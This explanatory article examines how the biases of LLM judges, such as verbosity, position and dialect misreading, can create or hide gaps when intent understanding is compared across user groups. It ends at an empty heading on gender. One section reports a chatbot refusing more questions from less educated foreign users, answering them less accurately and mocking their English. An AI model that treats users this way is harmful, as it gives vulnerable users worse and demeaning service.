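# How biases of LLM judges distort comparisons of intent understanding between user groups

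## What does it mean to score intent understanding with an LLM judge?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that an evaluator prompts to score or compare the outputs of AI systems. Evaluators use judges to score translations, summaries and chatbot conversations. Some now also use them to score a less well-defined property, intent understanding, which is whether a chatbot worked out what its user wanted. An evaluator who has these scores for many users can group them, for instance by dialect or first language, and check whether the system understands some groups better than others. These scores depend on the judge as well as the system. A judge that interprets one group's requests less accurately, or gives lower scores to the style of answer that group tends to receive, can create a difference in scores that the system did not cause, or hide one that it did.

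### One request in two dialects

Suppose two tenants have the same problem (the example is invented). One writes in Standard English:

> I usually pay my rent a few days late and my landlord has never charged me for it. This month he added a $75 fee. Can he do that?

The other writes in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak:

> I be paying my rent a few days late and my landlord ain't never charged me for it. This month he done added a $75 fee. Can he do that?

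"I be paying" describes a habit, as "I usually pay" does, and "done added" means the landlord has already added the fee. Both tenants want to know whether a landlord who has tolerated late payment can start charging for it.

One possible answer is curt: "Depends on your lease. If it has a late-fee clause, probably yes, but letting it slide for months can count against him in some states." Another opens with a warm sentence about how stressful money worries are, then sets out neat steps for paying on time, such as an automatic transfer and a later due date. The second answer is better written, but only the first shows that the system understood the question, because neither tenant asked how to pay on time.

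A judge can give an answer different scores for quality and for how well it serves the user's intent. In *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Peng (2026) had a judge score 540 answers from 1 to 5 on several criteria, including overall quality and "goal alignment", meaning whether the answer served the user's actual intent. In one case, a user needed a practical framework for deciding on penalties, and the system wrote a literary essay on law and morality. The judge gave the essay 4 for quality and 2 for goal alignment. This is one anecdote from a single author with a company affiliation. Peng also had no independent record of what each user wanted, so the case illustrates the distinction but doesn't show that the judge's 2 was accurate.

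Understanding also differs from correctness. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, imagine asking a model trained only on data from 2020 about the economy in 2023. The model may give the same outdated answer however the user phrases the question. The answer is wrong, but its consistency suggests that the model understood the request, and the paper bases its formal definition of intent comprehension on this consistency. Similarly, a system could understand both tenants perfectly and still get the law on late fees wrong.

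### Why judges took over from human raters

People used to do most of this marking, and many researchers still treat human ratings as the standard for checking other methods. But human rating is slow and expensive. Older automatic measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, compare an answer's wording with a reference answer, which works badly when a good answer can take many forms. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives an example in which a measure of shared words scores "The early Polish state" at zero against the reference answer "Poland", though a language model can recognise that the two mean the same thing in context.

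Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named LLM judging and published the first systematic study of it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had already graded chatbots with OpenAI's GPT-4 in a blog post, and other groups were trying the same thing. For the study, they wrote 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six chatbots, and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers they preferred, gathering about 3,000 votes. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judging in languages other than English, reports that LLM judging has become the dominant way to evaluate many text-generation tasks, though mostly in English.

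The 85% agreement figure did a lot to make LLM judges respectable, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem that they can judge intent understanding. The raters voted on which answer they preferred overall. Zheng and colleagues note that their study combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one measure of helpfulness, so the agreement does not show whether GPT-4 could assess understanding separately. Agreement also ranged from 70% for chatbots of similar strength to nearly 100% for chatbots far apart in strength. A comparison of user groups is probably nearer the 70% end, because it usually compares a system's answers to one group with the same system's answers to another.

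### Pointwise, pairwise and rubric scoring

An evaluator can put the question to a judge in several ways. In pointwise scoring the judge sees one answer and places it on a fixed scale. A short prompt for the purpose might read:

> Below are a user's request and an assistant's answer. On a scale from 1 to 10, how well did the assistant understand what the user wanted? Reply with the number only.

In pairwise judging the judge sees two answers and picks the better:

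> Below are a user's request and two answers, A and B. Which answer shows a better understanding of what the user wanted? Reply "A", "B" or "tie".

In pairwise judging, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, as Zheng and colleagues note. Pointwise scores can miss a subtle difference between two answers and are likely to shift more if the evaluator changes the judge model. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pointwise scoring with uses that need an absolute mark, such as educational feedback. Comparing user groups also needs absolute marks, because the evaluator wants an average for each group. Pairwise judging is harder to apply here because the two tenants' answers respond to differently worded requests, and the evaluator would have to decide which wording to show the judge.

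Rubric scoring tells the judge what earns each mark. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a body that brings together nine countries and the European Union, defines a rubric as a set of discrete scoring levels with explicit criteria for each, which evaluators develop with experts in the subject. For the tenants, a rubric prompt could be:

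> Below are a tenant's request and an answer. Give 2 points if the answer addresses whether the landlord may charge the fee and accounts for the months when he did not charge it. Give 1 point if it addresses the fee but not those months. Give 0 points if it addresses some other question. Ignore length, tone and spelling.

A rubric narrows the judge's task considerably. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) argues that this matters for the best-known judge biases, since a judge with a rubric neither compares two answers nor rates quality in general. However, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that a rubric's list of score levels works much like a multiple-choice question, and that models tend to prefer levels at particular places in the list.

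The wording of the prompt matters at least as much as the format. Under the default pairwise prompt from Zheng and colleagues, the judge decides which assistant better followed the user's instructions and answered the question, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Under a sample pointwise prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge assesses helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The pairwise prompt includes what the user asked for but combines it with depth and detail in a single verdict, and the pointwise prompt covers it only as far as "helpfulness" implies it. The polished answer about paying on time could get credit for depth, detail and clarity under such prompts, and an evaluator who reported the score as a measure of understanding would be mislabelling it.

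### The first list of biases

Zheng and colleagues also listed the judge biases that most later work starts from. One is position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To test for it, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, producing pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. The test was hard, because even people could not always tell the answers apart.

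An LLM judge shows verbosity bias when it favors an answer for its length rather than its content. In one test, researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list, and inserted the reworded copy above the original, which made the answer longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

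Their third bias, self-enhancement, is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, which later researchers mostly call self-preference. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to tell whether the bias existed. All these judges date from 2023, and the sizes of the biases may differ in current models.

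Some of the evidence on such biases comes from reward models, which developers train to give an answer a single number predicting human preference. *JudgeBench* (2024), which tests both LLM judges and reward models, has a reward model score each answer independently and treats the higher-scoring one as preferred. An ordinary reward model does not follow written instructions, so an evaluator cannot give it a rubric or tell it to disregard length. Findings about reward models are therefore only suggestive for judges. They are still relevant because developers often use reward models to train the chat models that evaluators later use as judges. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Zheng and colleagues cite it as the reason judges match human preferences so well. If a reward model overrates long answers, a judge trained with it could learn to do the same.

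### Why evaluators match the prompts

Comparing a judge's average scores on real conversations from speakers of each dialect can be misleading, because the groups may ask about different things. If one group asks more often about housing law and the other about recipes, and housing law is harder, the first group's scores will be lower even if the system understands both dialects equally well. Topic is then a confound, a factor that differs between the groups and also affects the score, so its effect gets mixed up with the effect of dialect.

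Matched prompts deal with this confound. They are requests with the same intent, worded as members of different groups would word them, like the two tenants' messages. Matching is possible because people can express the same intent in different ways. Kunievsky and Evans give the example of a traveller who needs to reach an airport terminal quickly and could ask for the fastest route, complain about the distance or ask for the gate of a particular flight. They produce equivalent prompts by translating a request through a chain of languages and back into English. The resulting prompts vary widely in wording but don't reflect how any particular community writes, so a study of dialect would need prompts that speakers of the dialect have written or at least checked.

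Matching the intent does not remove every confound. In Peng's experiment, the judge also scored how well each answer kept to the user's stated constraints. All 180 answers to short, simple requests, which contained no constraints to break, received a perfect 5. Answers to detailed requests, which did contain some, averaged 4.47. If members of one user group tend to spell out more of what they want, a judge with that criterion may score the answers they receive lower, even if the system understood both groups equally well.

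The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to identify the components of what they are measuring and measure them separately, or at least keep them from confounding the target. For the tenants, this would mean one score for whether the answer addressed the question about the fee, and separate scores for legal accuracy and tone. The Network also advises evaluators to check judges against human ratings on a representative sample. In a comparison of dialects, a sample without African American English would hardly be representative.

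### Two places where a judge can go wrong

A judge has to read two texts, the user's request and the system's answer, and it can misread either.

Suppose the judge takes "I be paying my rent a few days late" to mean that the tenant is late this month. It then misses the history of late payments without a fee, which the question depends on. The curt answer's remark about letting things slide seems irrelevant, and the steps for paying on time seem fairly apt, so the judge marks down a system that understood the tenant. It does not make this mistake with the Standard English version of the request.

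In the other case, the judge interprets the request correctly but misinterprets the answer. It may conclude that the system missed something because the answer is short, or that it missed nothing because the prose is fluent. When the answer is in a language the judge handles poorly, it may fail to follow the content at all. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* lists this risk among the main problems of judging outside English.

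Evaluators can make the first reading easier by telling the judge what the user wanted. *Omni Demand Understanding* (2026), a benchmark of how well models infer intent from audio and video as well as text, has the judge check each answer against key points derived from a human-verified annotation. Peng's judge, by contrast, had to infer the most likely intent whenever the request was short. A result on mathematics from Zheng and colleagues hints at why this difference matters. GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials, including answers to problems that it could solve when asked separately. When the researchers had it solve each problem first and then put its solution in the judging prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20. The answers it was judging had misled it. Something similar could happen with intent. After reading several confident steps for paying on time, a judge may start to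 see the tenant's message as a request for them.

A written statement of intent does not change the second reading, and agreement between judges is a poor test of either reading. *Omni Demand Understanding* reports that three judges re-scored the same stored outputs from three systems and all ranked the systems in the same order. This is reassuring about the ranking of systems but has little bearing on comparisons between user groups, because three judges that all misread the second tenant could agree just as well.

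## How does a judge's error become a gap between user groups?

When a judge misreads requests or answers, the resulting scoring errors distort a comparison between user groups if they are more common in one group, or if they raise one group's scores and lower the other's. This is called differential error. If a judge instead takes one point off every answer, each group's average falls by one point and the difference between the groups stays the same. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, points out that epidemiologists have long known about differential error, with a literature going back to 1954. For example, a medical test that misses more cases in one population than in another will distort any comparison of how common the disease is in the two.

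### What goes into a score

Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 10 for how well the system understood the user. A simple model of one such score S is:

> S = a·U + b·style + d(group) + noise

U is how well the system actually understood the request, on the same scale. The weight a is how many points the score rises when U rises by one point. If a = 1, the score changes by as much as understanding does, and if a = 0, understanding has no effect on the score.

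"Style" is a measurable feature of the answer other than its content, such as its length in hundreds of words, and b is the number of points the judge adds for each unit of it. The value of b differs from judge to judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for a small judge and about 0.13 for stronger ones.

The offset d(group) is the amount the judge adds to or subtracts from a score because of the user's group, when understanding and style are equal. For example, a judge has a negative offset for speakers of African American English if it misreads "I be paying my rent a few days late" and therefore marks down an appropriate answer. The language of the texts can also produce an offset, which may be why every evaluator in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) gave significantly different average scores to different languages.

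Noise covers everything else, including the variation an evaluator sees after running the same prompt twice. It averages out to zero over many answers.

The model is close to one that psychologists use for questionnaires. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), a critique of giving human personality tests to chatbots, models a person's score on a test question as a constant, plus a weight times the true trait, plus noise. The version for judges splits that constant into a part due to style and a part due to the group. This is still a simplification, since length might affect a real judge's score more for a weak answer than for a good one.

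Averaging the scores in each group and subtracting one average from the other gives the measured gap:

> measured gap = a·(true gap) + b·(style difference) + (difference in group offsets)

The true gap is the difference in average understanding, and only the first term depends on it. With enough answers the noise disappears, but the style and offset terms don't shrink, so a bigger study makes the same false gap look more certain.

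### A false gap and a hidden gap

Suppose a system understands speakers of Standard English and of African American English equally well, with an average of 7 out of 10 for each group, but its answers to the Standard English speakers are 80 words longer on average. The judge tracks understanding fully (a = 1) but also adds half a point for every 100 words, which puts the Standard English group ahead by 0.4 points. The judge also misreads some of the requests in African American English, which lowers that group's average score by 0.3 points. The measured gap is therefore 0.7 points, although the true gap is zero.

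Now suppose the system does understand one group worse, with understanding averaging 8 for Standard English and 7 for African American English. When it misunderstands a question, it tends to give long, friendly, general advice, like the steps for paying rent on time, so its answers to the second group are 160 words longer on average. The judge again adds half a point per 100 words, which raises that group's score by 0.8 points. If the judge's score also rises by 0.8 for each point of understanding, the true gap of one point lowers the group's score by 0.8, and the measured gap is zero.

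Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated a judge whose bias hides a real difference. In the simulation, a developer adds plain-writing rules to a system that gives feedback on practice job interviews. The rules improve the feedback by 1.5 points on a 25-point rubric but also make it shorter, and the judge rewards length. Over 60 interviews, the judge scored the plain version 0.08 points lower on average (95% confidence interval -1.15 to 0.98), so the developer would have concluded that the rules did nothing. Arawjo set the length bias to nearly cancel the improvement, so the example can't show how often this happens.

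Arawjo's example of a false difference uses real data. Trained human raters scored 860 essays by US students learning English, on four topics, and their scores did not differ significantly by topic. Six LLM judges scored the same essays, and their averaged scores did. On a five-point scale, the LLM panel scored essays on distance learning 0.17 points below essays on positive attitudes. Compared with the human raters, the panel had mainly overrated a third topic, being busy, by 0.15 points and underrated distance learning by 0.06. The judges were rating students' writing, not how well a system understood different users, but offsets of around a tenth of a point were enough to produce a significant difference that the human scores did not show.

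In both examples, the judge had passed the usual check against human ratings. Agreement in the simulation was 0.83 on a measure where 1 is perfect. For a random sample of the essays, it was 0.66 on another such measure, a level researchers conventionally call "substantial". Further simulations by Arawjo suggest that high agreement can even increase the risk of a spurious finding. On rating scales, the risk was greatest when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, and it returned to normal only above 0.99. A likely explanation is that the ratings of a judge that agrees closely with people contain little noise, so a small constant bias that more noise could have hidden becomes statistically significant.

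### Yes/no verdicts

An evaluator can also ask the judge for a plain verdict, understood or misunderstood, and compare the share of "understood" verdicts in each group. Two numbers then describe the judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly understood requests that the judge labels as understood. Specificity is the share of truly misunderstood requests that it labels as misunderstood. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard equation to connect them to the rate that the judge reports:

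> measured rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the system understood no requests, the judge would still mistakenly pass a share of them equal to 1 − specificity. Understanding a request raises its chance of passing from 1 − specificity to sensitivity, which gives the second part of the equation. An evaluator who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can invert the equation to estimate the true rate.

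A judge that makes both kinds of error pulls high and low rates towards a point in between. Lee and colleagues show that a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 overstates any true rate below 75% and understates any above it. With 0.95 and 0.80, the values in most of the invented cases below, that point is 80%.

| Invented case | True rates (A, B) | Sensitivity (A, B) | Specificity (A, B) | Measured rates (A, B) | True gap | Measured gap |
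|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors | 80%, 70% | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.80, 0.80 | 80%, 72.5% | 10 points | 7.5 points |
| False gap | 80%, 80% | 0.95, 0.85 | 0.80, 0.80 | 80%, 72% | 0 points | 8 points |
| Hidden gap | 80%, 70% | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.80, 0.60 | 80%, 78.5% | 10 points | 1.5 points |

Group A's numbers are the same throughout. The system understood 80 of the group's 100 requests. The judge wrongly rejects 4 of those 80 and wrongly accepts 4 of the 20 misunderstood requests, so the errors cancel out and the judge reports the correct 80%.

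In the equal-errors case, the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for group B as for group A, but the system misunderstood 30 of B's requests, so the judge has more to accept by mistake. It accepts 6 of those 30 and rejects 3.5 of the 70 that the system understood, so it counts 72.5 as understood. Equal error rates therefore still make the measured gap a quarter smaller than the true one.

In the false-gap case, the system understands both groups equally well, but the judge rejects 12 of the 80 requests from B that the system understood, instead of 4. This might happen if the judge misreads B's dialect.

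The hidden gap comes from the opposite mistake, where the judge accepts the answers to 12 of the 30 requests that the system misunderstood, perhaps because they are fluent and confident. This nearly makes up for the system's failures. If the judge's specificity for B fell further, to 0.50, it would report 81.5% for B, and the group that the system understood less well would appear better understood.

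Crayton expresses the same arithmetic in terms of net error, which is the share of requests a judge wrongly accepts minus the share it wrongly rejects. The measured gap differs from the true gap by the difference between the two groups' net errors. Group A's net error is zero in all three cases, while B's is +2.5 points with equal errors, -8 with the false gap and +8.5 with the hidden gap. A judge's overall accuracy does not show how net error differs between groups. With groups of equal size, the judge is right about 88% of the time both when it produces a false gap of 8 points and when it hides most of a true gap of 10.

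A judge's specificity can differ between groups even if the judge treats them the same way. Lee and colleagues note that length and style can affect a judge's error rates. For example, a judge might have a specificity of 0.80 for short answers and 0.50 for long ones. If the system gives short answers to all the A requests it misunderstands, and long answers to two thirds of the B requests it misunderstands, the judge's specificity will be 0.80 for A and 0.60 for B, as in the hidden-gap case. Here, the style term of the score equation appears as a difference in error rates.

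Crayton found differential error of roughly this kind in a study of pressure on chatbots. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, under several prompt conditions. One follow-up message neutrally asked the model to reconsider, and another expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. An automatic scorer, which used fixed rules and sent unclear replies to an LLM judge, labelled whether each reply made an unsupported claim about the invented subject. It found such claims 9.3 percentage points more often after the confident message than after the neutral one. When a separate LLM rated the same replies against a written rubric, the difference was only 2.3 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Two other comparisons kept their direction, though one shrank from 11.3 points to 7.0.

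In a balanced sample of 288 replies, this scorer had agreed with the LLM rater 92% of the time. Yet the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six conditions. With only 48 replies per condition, Crayton could not establish that those rates differed. The reference labels also came from an LLM, with no human check. The 7-point overstatement is therefore a disagreement between two automatic raters, and Crayton can only presume that the LLM rater is closer to the truth. The groups being compared were also prompts rather than people.

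Lee and colleagues provide a further hint that error rates vary with what is being judged. They compared six chatbots' win rates based on human votes with those based on LLM judges, and found that the judges' raw verdicts could rank the chatbots in the wrong order. A judge with the same sensitivity and specificity for every chatbot would shrink the differences between their win rates but, apart from sampling error, keep their order.

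### When a bias cancels

A judge's bias cancels out in a comparison between two groups if it is the same size in both and a point means the same thing across the whole scale. A judge that is one point too strict with everybody meets both conditions, as long as the evaluator compares average scores and no score hits the end of the scale.

A judge can make the same error for both user groups and still change the gap between them. Suppose scores stop at 10, and every answer to group A deserves a 10 and every answer to group B a 9. A judge that is one point too generous gives both groups 10, so the gap disappears. A pass mark can instead create a gap. Suppose an evaluator counts scores of 7 or more as "understood", and the judge scores every answer one point too low. Answers that deserve a 9 still pass, but answers that deserve a 7 fail. A group whose answers mostly deserve a 7 would then look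 far worse than one whose answers mostly deserve a 9, even though most answers to both groups deserve to pass.

If a judge gives yes/no verdicts with the same sensitivity and specificity for both user groups, its errors cancel in the comparison only when the groups' true rates are equal. Otherwise, a judge that does better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, can shrink the true gap but not widen or reverse it. Apart from sampling error, an evaluator who finds a gap with such a judge can trust its direction and should expect the true gap to be larger.

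A scoring method that combines several steps can produce different errors for two groups even if each step treats both groups the same way. Crayton's scorer applied fixed rules to clear replies and sent only unclear ones to an LLM judge, so the judge's errors affect a group more if it produces more unclear replies. If the judge wrongly passes a net 10% of unclear replies and the fixed rules make no net error, a group with 20% unclear replies gains 2 percentage points, and a group with 50% gains 5.

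Adjusting the judge won't help if the two sides of the comparison test different things. Crayton set one comparison aside because the follow-up on one side included an instruction to assume that the invented thing existed, so a model that made up an answer was following the prompt. An evaluator comparing user groups faces the same problem if the groups' prompts don't match in intent.

### Measurement invariance and differential rater functioning

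A fair comparison needs what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of a trait have the same chances of each score, whatever group they belong to. For judges, this means that the same understanding of a user's intent gets the same expected score, whatever dialect the user wrote in. Sühr and colleagues call invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) applies a similar standard to languages. If a translation doesn't change the correct verdict, it shouldn't change the judge's verdict either.

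With yes/no verdicts, invariance means equal sensitivity and specificity across user groups. Only the equal-errors case in the table satisfies it. Invariance therefore rules out a false gap but doesn't guarantee that a true gap will appear at full size.

A judge can apply the same rule to everyone and still violate invariance. Suppose its group offsets are zero and it rewards length equally for all users. If the system gives one group shorter answers, that group will get lower scores for the same understanding. An evaluator who tested the judge by rewriting the user's request in another dialect while keeping the answer the same would not detect this problem.

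Sühr and colleagues also describe a weaker form, metric invariance, in which the weight on the trait is the same for all groups but the constants may differ. A judge with only this property can't show which group the system understands better. It could still show whether a new version of the system improved more for one group than for the other, as long as the style differences and constants stayed the same between versions, because they would then cancel out when each group's old score is subtracted from its new one.

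Differential rater functioning occurs when a rater's severity varies between groups. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) gives the traditional example of an examiner who is biased towards some sub-groups of examinees. Its statistical model separates a rater's general severity from an extra term for each combination of rater and group. When one judge scores all the answers, its general severity cancels out of a comparison between groups, but the extra terms don't. In the paper's test, nine LLMs rated hate speech written by people, and 82 of the 126 extra terms were statistically significant. However, the groups in that test were the targets of the comments, not their authors.

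The bias may also be concentrated in a few requests. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, studied the equivalent problem in translated benchmarks, called differential item functioning. They tested whether translation made a question harder or easier after accounting for the language's overall difficulty, and traced much of the instability to particular questions. Similarly, an average offset of 0.3 points against African American English might mean that the judge takes 0.3 points off every answer, or that it takes 3 points off one answer in ten because it misreads one grammatical form, such as the habitual "be". The second fault would probably be easier to fix, but an evaluator would not find it by looking only at averages.

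### Style as a harm in its own right

One objection is that the style term shouldn't count as error. If a system gives speakers of African American English curter or more condescending answers than it gives other people, those users get worse service whether or not it understood them, so a judge that marks the answers down has detected a real problem.

Curt answers do harm users, but they call for a different remedy than misunderstanding does. To reduce misunderstanding, a developer might train the system on more text in the dialect or have it ask a question when a request is unclear. Fixing curt answers would mean changing the instructions or training examples that shape the system's tone. A developer who mistook the false gap of 0.7 points for misunderstanding could spend months collecting dialect data for a system that already understood the dialect, while its users kept getting curt answers.

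Combining the two harms in one score also lets a pleasant style offset a failure to understand. In the hidden-gap example, length and friendliness raised the system's score by as much as missing the question lowered it, but a tenant who receives one of these answers still doesn't know whether the landlord can charge the fee.

The judge's reaction to style also doesn't measure how much harm the style does. The weight b reflects what the judge rewards, and users may want something else. In Arawjo's simulation, the judge marked down the shorter feedback even though it was better. An evaluator who is worried about tone would do better to ask users from each group how the answers come across, and to report the result separately. The group offset, by contrast, doesn't correspond to anything the user received, so if a judge misreads a request and takes points off an apt answer, only the judge needs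 fixing.

The line between style and understanding is not always clear. If a tenant asks for a one-line answer or an explanation without legal jargon, a long or technical reply misses part of the request, so its length or vocabulary belongs under U. Most users don't state such preferences, though a casual message may suggest that its author would like a casual reply. Whether a formal reply then counts as a misunderstanding is a matter of definition, which evaluators need to settle before scoring and apply equally to every group.

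## Do AI systems answer different user groups in different styles?

A judge that rewards long or formal answers distorts a comparison between user groups only if one group receives longer or more formal answers than the other. To check this, researchers can count words or calculate reading level with a formula, but they need a rater to measure condescension or vagueness. Using an LLM judge as that rater makes the evidence circular, because a judge that rates one group's answers more harshly could create a style difference that isn't in the answers.

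### Dialects of English

The most detailed ratings by people are out of date, because they concern chatbots from 2023. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on everyday messages in ten varieties of English. These were Standard American, Standard British and eight varieties the paper calls minoritized, including African American, Indian, Nigerian and Jamaican English. Native speakers of each variety rated the replies on five-point scales for qualities such as comprehension of the message, condescension and stereotyping. On average, they rated GPT-3.5's replies to the minoritized varieties 9% worse for comprehension, 15% worse for condescension and 19% worse for stereotyping than its replies to the standard varieties. African American English was an exception on stereotyping.

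The researchers tested GPT-4 only with an instruction to imitate the writer's style. Compared with GPT-3.5 under the same instruction, GPT-4 scored 10% higher for comprehension but also 18% higher for stereotyping. Condescension did not differ significantly.

These percentages don't isolate the effect of dialect. The Standard American and British messages were Reddit posts, the Singaporean ones were texts and the Nigerian ones were letters. Each group of speakers also rated only its own variety, so a group of harsher raters would seem to have received worse replies. Still, the same users got replies that sounded more condescending and showed less comprehension, so a lower judge score for those replies could reflect either problem.

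Fleisig and colleagues also picked ten distinctive features of each variety, such as a grammatical construction or a local word, and measured what share of those in the messages reappeared in GPT-3.5's ordinary replies. The replies kept 78% of the features for Standard American English, 16% for Indian English and 3% for African American English. By this count, GPT-3.5 answered nearly everyone in something close to Standard American English, perhaps because it had less training text in the other varieties, or because reward models steered it towards mainstream English. A judge that ignores the user's dialect would therefore find little difference in style between the answers to different groups. But a judge that rewards an answer for matching the user's register could mark down the answers to most groups, because the style is further from their own.

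*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the explanations that language models gave for questions in Standard American and African American English, and found that their reading level differed by dialect. It used the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is based on sentence and word length and is higher for easier text. Explanations for the Standard American questions tended to score below 50, or college level, while those for the African American English questions more often scored 50 or above, which is the last year of high school or lower. The latter also contained more tentative words. Both differences come from direct counts of the text, so a judge's bias can't explain them. However, a judge that takes complex, confident prose as a sign of understanding would give the African American English speakers lower scores.

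### Less educated and non-native users

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) of MIT report a much cruder change of style. They put short user biographies in front of 1,817 multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3 8B. One biography described a neuroscientist with a Harvard PhD, and another described Alexei, who came from a small village in Russia, had little schooling and wrote in broken English.

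The researchers scored accuracy against an answer key, so the accuracy results don't depend on an LLM judge. On the science questions, Claude was right 95.6% of the time with no user biography, 91.7% for a less educated American and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. GPT-4 showed no significant difference in the same test. Claude also refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% with no biography. The researchers reviewed the refusals by hand and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated users.

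Some of the mocking replies were correct and helpful in content. Asked to name a diagram that shows values as the height of rectangles, Claude began its reply to Alexei, "A bar graph, Alexei. Bar graph is right answer." Claude understood the question and answered it correctly, but it imitated the user's English in a way many people would find insulting. A judge should give that reply full marks for intent understanding, but probably not for overall quality.

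Real users rarely introduce themselves this way. The researchers acknowledge that their biographies are caricatures and may exaggerate the effect. Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in March 2026, but the models date from 2024 or earlier. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication on later models.

For non-native users, the closest thing to a follow-up is *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), which varied the English instead of adding a biography. The researchers took real requests for writing help from Chinese-language chats and had a language model translate each one into English at several levels of skill. The levels could vary separately for organisation, vocabulary, spelling and other aspects of the writing. The researchers then gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

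Rule-based software counted the spelling and grammar mistakes, and few of those in the prompts carried over into the answers. An LLM judge, used for qualities that such software can't count, rated answers as weaker in organisation or vocabulary when the prompts were weak in the same respect. Using that second finding here is circular because it relies on an LLM judge, and the judge was not especially accurate. When it rated 656 texts by learners of English, its average scores correlated at 0.47 with the writers' known proficiency.

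A second judge scored the overall quality of the answers from 1 to 5. Raising one aspect of a prompt by one level on a four-level scale increased the score by 0.04 to 0.14 points. Zhou and colleagues gave this judge a clean translation of each request, so poor English in the prompt was less likely to make it misjudge an answer. Some of the increase could still come from the judge's preference for well-written answers. The prompts were also not written by learners and only simulate second-language English.

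### Accents

Speech models respond to audio rather than a transcript, so a user's accent can affect the answer even when the words are identical. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) used voice cloning to record 40 questions in six English accents, each in a male and a female voice, with and without hesitations. Three speech models answered each recording, for a total of 2,880 answers.

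The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, saw only the text of the question and the answer, without the speaker's accent or gender. Because the words of each question were the same for every accent, the judge had no way of misreading one group's requests more than another's. The group offset in the score equation is therefore zero by design, and any systematic gap must come from the answers. For helpfulness, the results depended on the method:

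| Method | Rater | Material | Result for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, 1 to 5 | LLM judge | 2,880 answers | No significant effect of accent (p = 0.33) |
| Pairwise, both orders | LLM judge | 1,350 pairs | Eastern European speech won 142 comparisons and lost 192 (p = 0.007) |
| Best and worst of six | LLM judge | 238 sets | No accent significantly different from US English |
| Best and worst of four | 18 people | 420 rankings | Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly below US English |

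The pairwise p-value probably overstates the evidence a little, because Eastern European speech was the lowest of six accents and one had to come last. But the human raters, who also didn't know the accents, ranked it last too. If they were right, an evaluator who relied only on the pointwise scores would have missed a real difference between the answers. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues suggest that the scale was too coarse, with many scores bunched at 3.

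It is harder to say whether the difference was one of style. The judge also rated formality and condescension, but those ratings are circular, and they showed no significant effect of accent in the pointwise test. The researchers counted length directly. Answers that the judge scored 1 or 2 for helpfulness had a median of 269 characters, against 517 for those it scored 4 or 5. Because this compares answers by score rather than by accent, it doesn't show that speakers with Eastern European accents got shorter answers. All but four of the 879 low-scoring answers came from two of the three models, so the difference in length may be mostly between terse models and a wordier one.

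Mishearing is a plausible explanation for LFM2-Audio, which had the widest spread in helpfulness, 0.59 points between Southern British and Eastern European speech. When the researchers had it transcribe the recordings, its error rate was 15.1% for Southern British and 57.4% for Eastern European, although it sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing it. The other two models transcribed all the accents about equally well. The study used only two voices per accent, so it can't fully separate the effect of an accent from that of a particular speaker.

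### Phrasing associated with gender

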